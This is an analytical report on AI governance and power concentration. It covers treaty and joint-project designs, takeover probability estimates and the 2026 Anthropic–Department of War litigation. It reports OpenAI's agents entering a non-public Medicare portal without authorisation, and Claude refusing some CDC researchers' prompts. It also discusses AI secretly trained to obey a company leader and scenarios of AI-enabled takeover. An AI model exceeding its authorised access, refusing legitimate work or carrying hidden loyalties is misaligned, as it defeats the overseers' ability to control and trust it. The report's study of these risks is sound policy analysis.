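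Perplexity, the measure OpenAI now suggests for its shared limits, has a similar gap. It measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Perplexity may track general capability, but inspectors can't use it to determine whether a model would help a president cancel an election.

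OpenAI suggested in 2023 that companies could start by adopting parts of the scheme voluntarily. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are now creating a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, though Inc. Russia reports that they have not agreed on key questions. The heads of Meta and Nvidia object that such rules would mainly protect the market's leaders from competition, which is close to what Stigler's theory would predict. If the three companies ran the authority themselves, it would also have little reason to help a government discipline all of them at once.

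### A joint project

CERN shows that rival countries can run an expensive laboratory together, but its rules would be hard to apply to AI. Its founding convention excludes military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. Members of an AI laboratory would want help with defence, and publishing a dangerous model would give everyone access to it. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) suggests a satellite network as another precedent, because AGI would probably have mainly commercial uses, but doesn't claim that it is clearly better than CERN.

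In Forethought's plan, the founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and four countries essential to making chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to develop AGI. Nobody else in a member country could use more than 10^27 FLOP (floating-point operations, or arithmetic steps) to train a model without the project's permission.

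Countries outside the project that respected the same limit would receive a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The project would exclude countries that broke the limit from all AI-related trade. China could join later as an ordinary member, and Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that more likely.

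The United States would gain money, talent and a secure supply of chips from its partners. If it preferred to proceed alone, these partners could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines or sell them to China. Forethought admits that such threats look unlikely today, but thinks countries would behave differently if they expected AGI soon and feared losing all their influence.

A monopoly would let the project pause at dangerous moments without a competitor overtaking it. But to secure its lead, the project would train models three or even ten times larger than anyone would otherwise build, which would bring AGI sooner. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* accepts this in exchange for more control. In a footnote, the author reports having since become more hesitant about the whole idea, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to solve alignment.

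Under Bostrom's plan, one or more companies would develop AGI under the laws of their host country, probably the United States, without a new international organisation. Foreigners could buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country, and the host government would promise not to nationalise the companies, impose punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell. Rival states would have less reason to race or sabotage the companies if their own citizens stood to profit from them. Bostrom expects property law to hold up better under pressure than a new international institution.

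Bostrom also argues that this would be fairer than a purely American project. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. A project owned equally by all Americans would score about 0.96 worldwide, because it would exclude 95.8% of humanity. He estimates that ownership of the world's shares is slightly more equal, with a score between 0.90 and 0.92.

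But control could remain concentrated even if profits were spread more fairly. In Bostrom's example, a company has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If it issued 90 shares of the first class, 9 of the second and one of the third, the owner of that one share would have 1,000 of the 1,180 votes, or about 85%. Bostrom says votes should ideally be widely spread too, and a limit on each holder's votes could ensure this.

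The host government could still restrict exports, so foreign shareholders could also own part of a company whose products they were not allowed to buy. The promises that protect the company from its host would make corporate capture easier. In Bostrom's single-company version, the government would waive antitrust law and hold back competitors, leaving itself no other supplier if the company refused its demands.

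### Who could outvote the United States

Forethought's plan gives the United States 52% of the shares and the other eight founders a combined 15%. It reserves 10% for countries in good standing and sells the remaining 23% in stages. Companies can buy shares but can't vote them. Most decisions need a simple majority, while major ones, such as deploying a model or changing the treaty, need two-thirds. The plan leaves unclear the important question of whether the reserved 10% carries votes.

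The table assumes that shares without votes drop out of the count. It considers only the two-thirds rule for shares.

| Which shares vote | US share of the votes | What the US needs for a major decision |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 52 of 100, or 52% | Another 14.7 points |
| All except the reserved 10% | 52 of 90, or 57.8% | Another 8 points |
| All except the 23% for sale, because companies bought it | 52 of 77, or 67.5% | Nothing |
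| Only the founders' shares | 52 of 67, or 77.6% | Nothing |

With 52% of the votes, the United States could make every ordinary decision alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. If every share voted, the United States could reach that threshold with the support of all eight other founders, who would together hold 15%. Those eight could not block a major decision without winning over countries that had bought shares later, because blocking would take more than a third of the votes. If American technology companies bought the whole 23%, the United States could make even major decisions alone.

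A second rule, described in Forethought's summary of the plan, would prevent this by also requiring two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, to agree to a major decision. Any four founders could then block it, however few shares they held. The four chipmaking countries could block it together, as could Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. To pass a major decision, the United States would need support from at least one country in each group. But the draft treaty that accompanies the plan omits this rule, so under that text the United States' partners could lose their veto.

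Even with both rules, the other members could only stop the project from acting. Enforcing the treaty is a major decision, which requires two-thirds of the vote, and the other members never have more than 48 of the 100 shares. They could not punish the United States for secretly training its own model unless the treaty barred a country from voting on its own case. The list of major decisions also doesn't include how the project uses a model internally before deploying it. Those decisions would presumably need only a simple majority, so the United States alone could decide to use an unreleased model to help develop the next one.

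Forethought limits the partners' influence to a few decisions because it thinks the United States would refuse anything more and that a project run by committee would be slow. It may well be right about American politics, but its plan leaves countries outside the founding group with almost no protection from the founders except a promise.

### Forbidding superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of the limit in Forethought's plan. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ban would cover a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. People could keep using existing AI systems.

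The draft also forbids anyone to keep more computing power than 16 H100s, which are common AI chips, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, they would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and almost two years to reach 10^24. A small company could therefore train modest models freely but would struggle to train a forbidden one in secret.

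The limits would not hold for long without restrictions on research, because better methods let developers do more with the same hardware. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 4 × 10^21 in five years, below the level that anyone would monitor. The draft therefore bans research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues believe only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Inspectors would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers, among other methods.

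The proposal is one of several treaty drafts. Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such drafts, found that they generally set lower thresholds than existing laws. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, prefers a slowdown to a ban. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes his "Plan A", a verified deal between the United States and China. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would spread development over many years, perhaps a decade, and divide power among more companies and countries. A slowdown would give courts and legislatures time to adapt, but they would have to keep adapting as developers produced stronger systems.

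Common Dreams reports that Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a US bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. It would also pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules were in place. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, the next developer might take a couple of years. The council they propose would therefore press other countries to join by offering security and access to AI, and would use sanctions if those offers failed.

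They admit that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist, and warn that delay would make the agreement more invasive. If someone had already trained a system that could automate AI research, governments would have to control how people ran existing models as well as how they trained new ones. That would bring inspectors into far more ordinary businesses and move the agreement closer to the surveillance regime that OpenAI warned about in 2023.

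### Bargaining over atoms and satellites

In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to control them to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium mines, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. It tested its own bomb in 1949.

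The two governments disagreed about who should take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors while the United States still had the bomb. Under the Soviet counterproposal, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check that others were not building bombs in secret. A country that leads in AI and its nearest rival would face the same problem. Scher and colleagues suggest beginning with measures that build confidence and make research more transparent, which would put each side at less risk if the other backed out.

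Intelsat's founders agreed much faster. In 1962 the United States passed a law to create a global satellite system, and the partners signed the first agreements in 1964. The United States could have built the network alone, but it wanted to win favour with developing countries during the Cold War, and feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a monopoly that served only rich countries. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, realised they lacked the technology, and negotiated for the best terms they could get.

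The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% of the votes, which it could reach only with some European support. For some of these decisions, such as budgets and launches, the additional requirement fell to 8.5% if the members still disagreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so Europe could delay a launch but not block it permanently. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

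These agreements were temporary, and the permanent ones that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40%. The American company that managed the system also lost that role. A founder can therefore give up control peacefully, at least when it has promised to renegotiate and everyone expects its lead to shrink. In AI, the founder's lead might grow instead. A majority of the votes in Intelsat never gave the United States the means to conquer another member. Armed forces also kept their own satellites outside the organisation, which suggests that members of an AI project might keep their most dangerous systems outside it too.

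The Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, illustrates the danger of withdrawal. Countries can leave it with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty also let five countries keep their weapons, and the same five have vetoes on the Security Council. Most other governments accepted this inequality, partly because they feared that their neighbours would build bombs too. An AI treaty could win wide support in the same way without restraining the states that wrote it.

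A country that left an AI treaty could move faster than North Korea did after leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty if it already had the hardware. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft treaty leaves this risk because it does not require existing chips to be destroyed. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to respond. But people would lose the AI services they already use, so the draft relies instead on inspectors and a credible threat of enforcement.

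### If the world body abuses its power

An organisation strong enough to restrain the United States and China could also threaten everyone else. The danger would be greatest with a joint project that had the world's only advanced AI, because, as in de Figueiredo and Weingast's model, members would lose too much by leaving. Its directors could give their own countries better terms, or an engineer could build a secret loyalty into the AI. No rival project could help the victims resist, and citizens could not vote the directors out.

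**Divided keys** are Forethought's main protection. The project would encrypt the model's weights and split the key among the nine founders, so that at least six would have to combine their parts to unlock the weights. One method, Shamir's secret sharing, hides the key at the point where a curve crosses the vertical axis of a graph and gives each founder a different point on the curve. If the curve were a straight line, any two founders could find the key, because two points determine a line, but one founder alone would learn nothing. Requiring six founders takes a more complicated curve, one that takes six points to determine.

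To use the model, however, the founders have to unlock it. Half of the project's computers would be in the United States, and soldiers could seize them while the model was running. Forethought would therefore also give every founder's leaders access to switches that shut the data centres down. If any founder could use the switches alone, even a small one such as New Zealand could stop the whole project, and might ask for concessions in return for not doing so. Forethought suspects that the United States would reject the switches, and mentions a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. Neither version would undo what the model had already produced, such as a weapon design.

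A narrow mandate works better for an inspectorate than for a project that builds AI. If plotters took over an authority that could only inspect and delay, they could protect a favoured company or harass its competitors, but they would not have an army of AI systems. Because of its narrow mandate, however, the authority could do little about state oppression, which is also true of OpenAI's proposal. Mandates can also grow. Scher and colleagues want their research ban to be as narrow as possible, but expect that it may have to cover new kinds of AI. A court that could strike down extensions would help, as long as the authority's strongest members did not choose all the judges.

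Forethought's treaty would also be temporary. The founders would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. If they developed AGI in 2030, the United States' partners might have to wait until 2035 to negotiate again. That delay was reasonable for satellites, but five years after an intelligence explosion, the United States might no longer need its partners' chips or money. A deadline before AGI would let the partners negotiate while they could still withhold something the United States needed. An expiry date would suit a ban even less, because governments would start preparing to race as the date approached.

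Scher and colleagues want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, so that neither a government nor a world body could capture it. They argue that on the present path, perhaps one to ten people would control the first such system, with little public oversight. They consider the risk from inspectors small by comparison. They accept that the lists of chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government, and propose to limit that risk with narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries.

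This is a strong reply on superintelligence itself, but the ban would leave other forms of power open to capture. Governments could still use existing models to watch their citizens, and the council, at first just the United States and China, would decide who could train new ones. Each would have good reason to expose the other's cheating, a check that a single world government would lack. But the two might also agree to ignore each other's repression and to keep chips from countries that displeased them both. Adding members would make such a bargain harder, but Scher and colleagues want few members so that the council can act quickly.

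The council would also decide when the ban ended. The draft suggests waiting until researchers have solved alignment problems reliably for years and there is a global project to continue development cautiously. World leaders could also require protection against concentrated power. Whoever ran the global project would have the only legal route to superintelligence, so the other members would need to settle its voting rules before they gave up the right to refuse.

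## Which of the three dangers is most likely?

Most proposals for controlling advanced AI reduce one danger at the risk of increasing another, so people's preferences depend partly on which danger they expect. People tend to favour state control if they fear companies most and to resist it if they fear governments most. Nationalising the leading developer could be a serious mistake if a president is much more likely than a chief executive to seize power with AI, but leaving the developer independent could be a serious mistake if the reverse is true.

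The answer also depends on how severe a case has to be to count. State oppression is already common. 80,000 Hours notes that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. It adds that no company earns as much as 1% of world GDP, so even the richest company starts much further from world power than a large state does. The extreme cases, in which AI gives a few people lasting control over everyone else, are harder to rank.

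### Estimates for heads of government and company leaders

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), a post for Forethought's newsletter by the LessWrong user nonplus, estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. This assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve alignment. The post's estimates have wide ranges because the author combined gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs were more detailed gut estimates.

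Those assumptions may not hold. Someone who gave superintelligence an 80% chance of arriving this century, and alignment a 50% chance of being solved if it did, would multiply 23% by 0.8 and 0.5 to get about 9%. That would be a minimum, since a small group might also seize power with only partly aligned AI. Doubts about alignment are common among specialists. Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, says that if developers built AI as fast as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be something like a coin flip.

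The limit of 25 people also narrows what the estimates cover. Permanent world rule by a group the size of the Chinese Communist Party's Politburo, which had 24 members when the party chose it in 2022, would count. Rule by 200 wealthy families would not, and neither would a democracy that dominated every other country while its own citizens kept their votes. The estimates therefore include only part of international domination, and they leave out smaller cases of capture and oppression.

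More than half of the 23% involves a head of government. In one of the two largest routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. A small group already runs an autocracy, so its rulers would not need a coup at home if their country gained a decisive lead over others. The result would combine state oppression with international domination.

Overtaking the democracies would be hard, however. In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (October 2026), Forethought's Avi Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. He warns that China could erase the American lead in research by stealing models or technical secrets. But with a ninth of the hardware, China could run only about a ninth as many copies of a stolen model. To pull ahead, it would probably also need years to build more chips, or a disaster that deprived the democracies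 of theirs.

In the other major route, the head of a democratic government teams up with a leading AI company. The company can supply the AI, and the head of government can command the army and call off investigations. Citizens could face both state oppression and corporate capture, so this route doesn't fit under just one of the three dangers.

Routes involving a company leader add up to only about 8%. nonplus's main reason is that the government would probably notice the company's growing power and could step in. This reason applies to a leader acting alone, but not to one allied with the president, so the 8% seems to exclude that alliance, although the wording could include it.

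The difference is large. Suppose, for illustration, that the alliance accounts for 5 of the 23 percentage points. If the 8% excludes the alliance, company leaders take part in routes that add up to 13 points, more than half the total. If the 8% includes it, they take part in routes that add up to 8 points, and only 3 of those come from acting without a head of government.

### How a company could overpower a state

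A company might overpower its government if its AI improved quickly enough. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. She argues that once AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become a vast gap in capability.

The gap would matter because defending against AI increasingly requires AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. If one company's systems were far ahead, no rival's would be good enough to defend against them, so people might have to rely on that company's own systems for protection, as in Cotra's example of using Claude to defend against Claude.

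The company could sell its AI to the army and the police. If it had secretly trained the AI to obey its chief executive, that person could control systems the government relied on. Or the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

Cotra considers trying to keep several companies at the same level, but this would be hard to arrange, and a closer race would leave each company less time for safety work. She is more interested in two rules that would require companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. A third party would need to verify compliance with both rules. The first rule would end a company's exclusive access to its best models, but it could also put dangerous capabilities on sale before anyone had prepared for them.

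Cotra doesn't estimate how likely any of this is, so her argument is compatible with the 8%. Someone could accept every step of it and still doubt that progress will be fast enough. Linch, a commenter on Cotra's essay, thinks partial or full nationalisation is much more likely, with the executive branch controlling model releases and much of what the AI is trained to do. In that case, the same technical lead would increase the danger from the government.

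### Speed, secrecy and force

Cotra's argument depends most on the speed of progress. According to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano sees a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Ramez Naam (2026) expects a less concentrated outcome, arguing that competition among closed developers makes monopoly less likely and that open-weight models reduce the risk further. The close race so far fits both views, because Cotra expects the gap to open only once AI has taken over much of the research.

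Fast progress would make an autocracy less likely to overtake the democracies. If superintelligence took thirty years to arrive, China would have time to build as many chips as the United States. If it took two years, the winner would more likely be the leading American company, or whoever controlled that company. Someone who expects fast progress therefore has reason to worry more about American executives and presidents, and less about China overtaking the United States.

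Cotra and nonplus also differ on how much a government would notice. A company can't easily hide a large data centre, but it can hide what a model does if nobody outside the company uses the model. Some evidence on this comes from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents got into a non-public portal for Australian Medicare statistics, among other systems, without anyone at the company having ordered it. According to Forethought, OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. Any organisation that learned of the activity only from OpenAI would probably struggle to detect AI activity that a company was trying to conceal.

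A government that noticed the danger would still need enough force to act on it. Today it could arrest a company's executives or cut off the electricity to a data centre. Anthropic complied when the US government restricted two of its models in 2026. But *By strong default ASI will end liberal democracy*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that whoever controls superintelligence could defeat any opposition. In its scenario, DARPA, the US military's research agency, builds the first superintelligence and the head of the programme decides to seize power. A president could therefore lose control to a subordinate as well as to a company.

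A company would therefore be most vulnerable after the government recognised its intentions but before the company had its own weapons. It could invent a new drone in an afternoon and still need months to manufacture enough to resist an army. The government would have less time to respond if its own weapons already ran on the company's AI.

### Past coups and democratic breakdowns

Historically, soldiers and politicians have seized power far more often than companies have. A dataset compiled by the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne lists 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded, or nearly four a year.

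These figures can't show whether companies are less dangerous than governments, because Powell and Thyne count only attempts by the military or other elites within the state to remove a sitting leader. Their data would leave out a company acting from outside the state, or a president who used an AI company's help to stay in office.

Research on democratic breakdown covers more of the second case. Hugo Chávez in Venezuela and Viktor Orbán in Hungary both won elections and then weakened the institutions that could restrain them. V-Dem, a research project that measures democracy around the world, counted 42 countries becoming more autocratic in 2023. That count doesn't show who was responsible in each country, but Venezuela and Hungary give good reason to take the danger from elected leaders seriously.

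The best-known example of a company with this kind of power is the East India Company. Daily Sabah's *Techno-oligarchy* describes how it acquired an army, collected taxes and governed territory, and claims that SpaceX is a more powerful successor. That is an exaggeration, since SpaceX controls important satellites but has no army and governs no country. The East India Company conquered states in India but not Britain, whose government gradually tightened its control over the company and took over its territories in 1858. An AI company might likewise find it easier to overpower a small foreign country than its home country.

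All of this happened when nobody could control a country without large numbers of people, and states usually commanded most of the soldiers. If AI replaced those soldiers, companies would lose one of their main disadvantages. There are no past cases from which to estimate how often a company would win if its AI were far better than the army's. Most coups also took place in poorer countries with weaker institutions than the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

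History may also be a poor guide to how long a takeover would last. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that war, resistance and failed succession plans typically brought down totalitarian states. AI could help a ruler suppress resistance and perhaps keep enforcing the ruler's instructions after he or she died. A takeover that would once have ended within decades might then become permanent, so even a fairly unlikely one could do enormous harm.

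### How the ranking could change

Changing one assumption can be enough to reverse the ranking. Suppose the 8% covers only company leaders who act without a head of government, and the other 15 percentage points all belong to heads of government. Suppose also that a company leader has a 20% chance of taking control if progress is fast and a 4% chance if it is slow. With a 25% chance of fast progress, the average is:

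0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 4% = 8%

The 20%, 4% and 25% are hypothetical figures chosen to match the published estimate. The table shows how the probabilities change if someone accepts the 20% and 4% but thinks fast progress is more likely than 25%. As the probability that company leaders take control rises, the probabilities of all other outcomes fall proportionally, including those in which no small group takes control.

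| Chance of fast progress | Company leaders take control | Heads of government take control |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8% | 15% |
| 50% | 12% | 14.3% |
| 75% | 16% | 13.7% |

Company leaders are the greater danger if the chance of fast progress is above about 63%. People who agree on what a company could do with a large lead may therefore still disagree about whether to fear companies or governments more, because they estimate the chance of fast progress differently.

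Nationalisation could reverse the ranking again. In the bottom row, fast progress accounts for 15 of the company leaders' 16 percentage points. If the government took over the company in half of those cases, and the head of government then seized power just as the company leader would have, 7.5 points would move from company leaders to heads of government. That would leave 8.5% for company leaders and 21.2% for heads of government. The total chance of a takeover would stay at 29.7%.

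### The limits of personal estimates

Other people's estimates differ widely. *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, another LessWrong post, gives a probability of more than 50% that the current path leads by default to stable autocracy. This isn't directly comparable with the 23%, because an autocracy could have more than 25 people in charge. Even if both estimates used the same definition, we couldn't tell which was better calibrated, because there is no record of similar events.

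Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* criticises seemingly precise claims about catastrophic risk, and argues that people should examine the assumptions and mathematics behind them. Small differences between guesses can greatly change the result. If a takeover requires five steps, each with a 60% chance of succeeding once the previous ones have, the chance that all five succeed is about 8%. If each step has a 70% chance, it is about 17%. Few people can reliably tell a 60% hunch from a 70% one, so a detailed model based on hunches may be no more accurate than a single guess, but it does let critics see which step they disagree with.

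Rough estimates can still help test a policy. Suppose again that there is an 8% chance that a company leader takes control of the future and a 15% chance that a head of government does. Even if nationalisation removed the entire danger from company leaders, it would make a takeover more likely overall if it raised the danger from heads of government above 23%. Its supporters would need to explain how courts and legislatures could prevent such an increase. Opponents who accept the same estimates would need their own plan for dealing with the 8% risk from company leaders.

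## Do companies and governments limit each other or join forces?

In nonplus's estimates, an alliance between a head of government and a leading AI company is one of the two most likely routes to an extreme concentration of power. Proposals for companies and governments to limit each other assume that each will resist the other's abuses. This assumption had an early test in the United States in 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for two purposes and the government tried to cut the company off from all federal and defence work. They were still in court in late November, but on December 3 Anthropic's representatives met officials of the same administration to discuss a voluntary agreement on AI safety.

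### The uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin reviewed both sides' evidence in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the fullest account of what followed. Anthropic's terms let the Department of War use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The department had worked under those limits without treating them as a security risk. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

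That autumn the two sides began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, and the department asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. In emails to Under Secretary Emil Michael, Amodei argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough to control lethal weapons on its own. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

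These limits existed only in the contract, so they gave Anthropic less control than either side's public statements suggested. Anthropic couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model it had already delivered. If officials had used Claude to compile a list of protesters, the company would probably have learned of it only from a leak or a news report.

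The government's best evidence that Anthropic wanted a veto is Michael's account of a meeting in December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time to get permission for an exception to either limit. No army would want to wait for a supplier's permission during an attack. But the department would have needed permission only for the two prohibited uses, and it could have bought another company's system for those.

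### The government's response

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Lin pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

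Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Departments that depended on it had up to six months to do so. He also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help with the transition. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this ban would have stopped Amazon and Google, which both sell cloud services to the military, from renting Anthropic the computers it needs.

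Anthropic estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Its agreement with the department was worth at most $100 million a year on average, so by Anthropic's estimate the punishment could cost at least 20 times as much as losing the agreement alone. A company deciding whether to refuse the government has to consider the larger loss. Anthropic could survive such a loss, but a smaller developer might not.

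Most of the executive branch complied with the order immediately. Within about a week, the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs, among others, had begun removing or suspending Claude. None had reported a problem with Claude that would explain the timing. Lin later ruled that most of the agencies had acted unlawfully, because they had no legal authority for the sanction beyond the president's instruction.

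Michael wrote the department's justification, a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet on March 4, the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, Michael wrote in an email to Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here." Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of the company and might then have quietly made a deal with it.

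Thayer (2026) defends the department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He agrees that the government can't end judicial review by invoking national security, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when the supplier of an essential system keeps control over its lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but it doesn't justify stopping a defence contractor from using Claude in its civilian business. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW*, the government conceded that no statute authorised that part of the ban.

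### Two laws and two rulings

The department had invoked two laws, as Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* explains, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court. It filed both cases on March 9. Lin suspended the measures before her on March 26 and ruled on them in August. The appeals court in Washington, D.C., left the other designation in force and ruled on it in September.

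| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Must the supplier have a hostile motive? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Ruling | August 27: the designation was unlawful | September 25: the exclusion was lawful, by two votes to one |
| Practical effect | Blocks that designation and the ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic | Keeps Claude out of the department's systems and out of contractors' work for it |

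Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for public statements protected by the First Amendment and had penalized it without first giving it a chance to respond. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* quotes her warning that national security "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". But she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, and she left the department free to choose its suppliers.

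The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2026) gave the department much more latitude, declining in April to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against interference in how the department obtained AI during a war. At the May hearing, described in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box". That is true, but the government had conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so Rao's concern would apply equally to the systems that replaced it.

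Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority in the September decision required only that Hegseth's judgment be reasonable. The majority relied on evidence that Claude had turned down questions from researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. It didn't dispute Lin's finding that the company had no hostile motive, but held that under this law a supplier could be a risk without one. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought both laws required malicious intent.

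Lin had described what seem to be the same two incidents very differently. In Lin's account, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using a commercial version of Claude that refused some prompts, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive did question Claude's use in an operation, but Amodei assured the department before the ban that the company did not object. Officials who want to remove a supplier can usually find a few incidents like these, so the standard of proof matters a lot.

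The September ruling also creates a problem for law-following AI, which O'Keefe and colleagues propose as a check on government. A model trained to refuse unlawful orders will sometimes refuse a lawful one by mistake. If the possibility of refusal is enough to exclude a supplier, an official who wants an obedient system can cite the safeguard as a security risk. The court did not require officials to reject such models, but the department that the safeguard is meant to restrain would decide whether to buy one.

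On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the petition (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported on November 18 that the government had replied that the case raised no legal question important enough for the full court. The court had not decided on the request by November 20. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely, because since 2018 the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's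 Case Next?*).

### What the other developers did

By September 10, the department had moved about 90% of its classified work from Claude to other models, according to Michael. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports his claim that soldiers preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster. Michael has an interest in calling the change a success, but nobody disputes that the department found replacements. Anthropic's refusal therefore caused the military some delay and inconvenience without depriving it of advanced AI.

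Michael also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whichever company made it. Forethought also advises governments to use several suppliers, but in this case having other suppliers available made it easier for the department to punish the company that refused.

The other developers behaved much like the merchants in Weingast's model, who stand aside when the ruler robs only the farmers. OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the break. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater". However, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and technology trade associations also filed in its support. The docket lists more than a dozen briefs on Anthropic's side and only one, by Thayer, on the department's.

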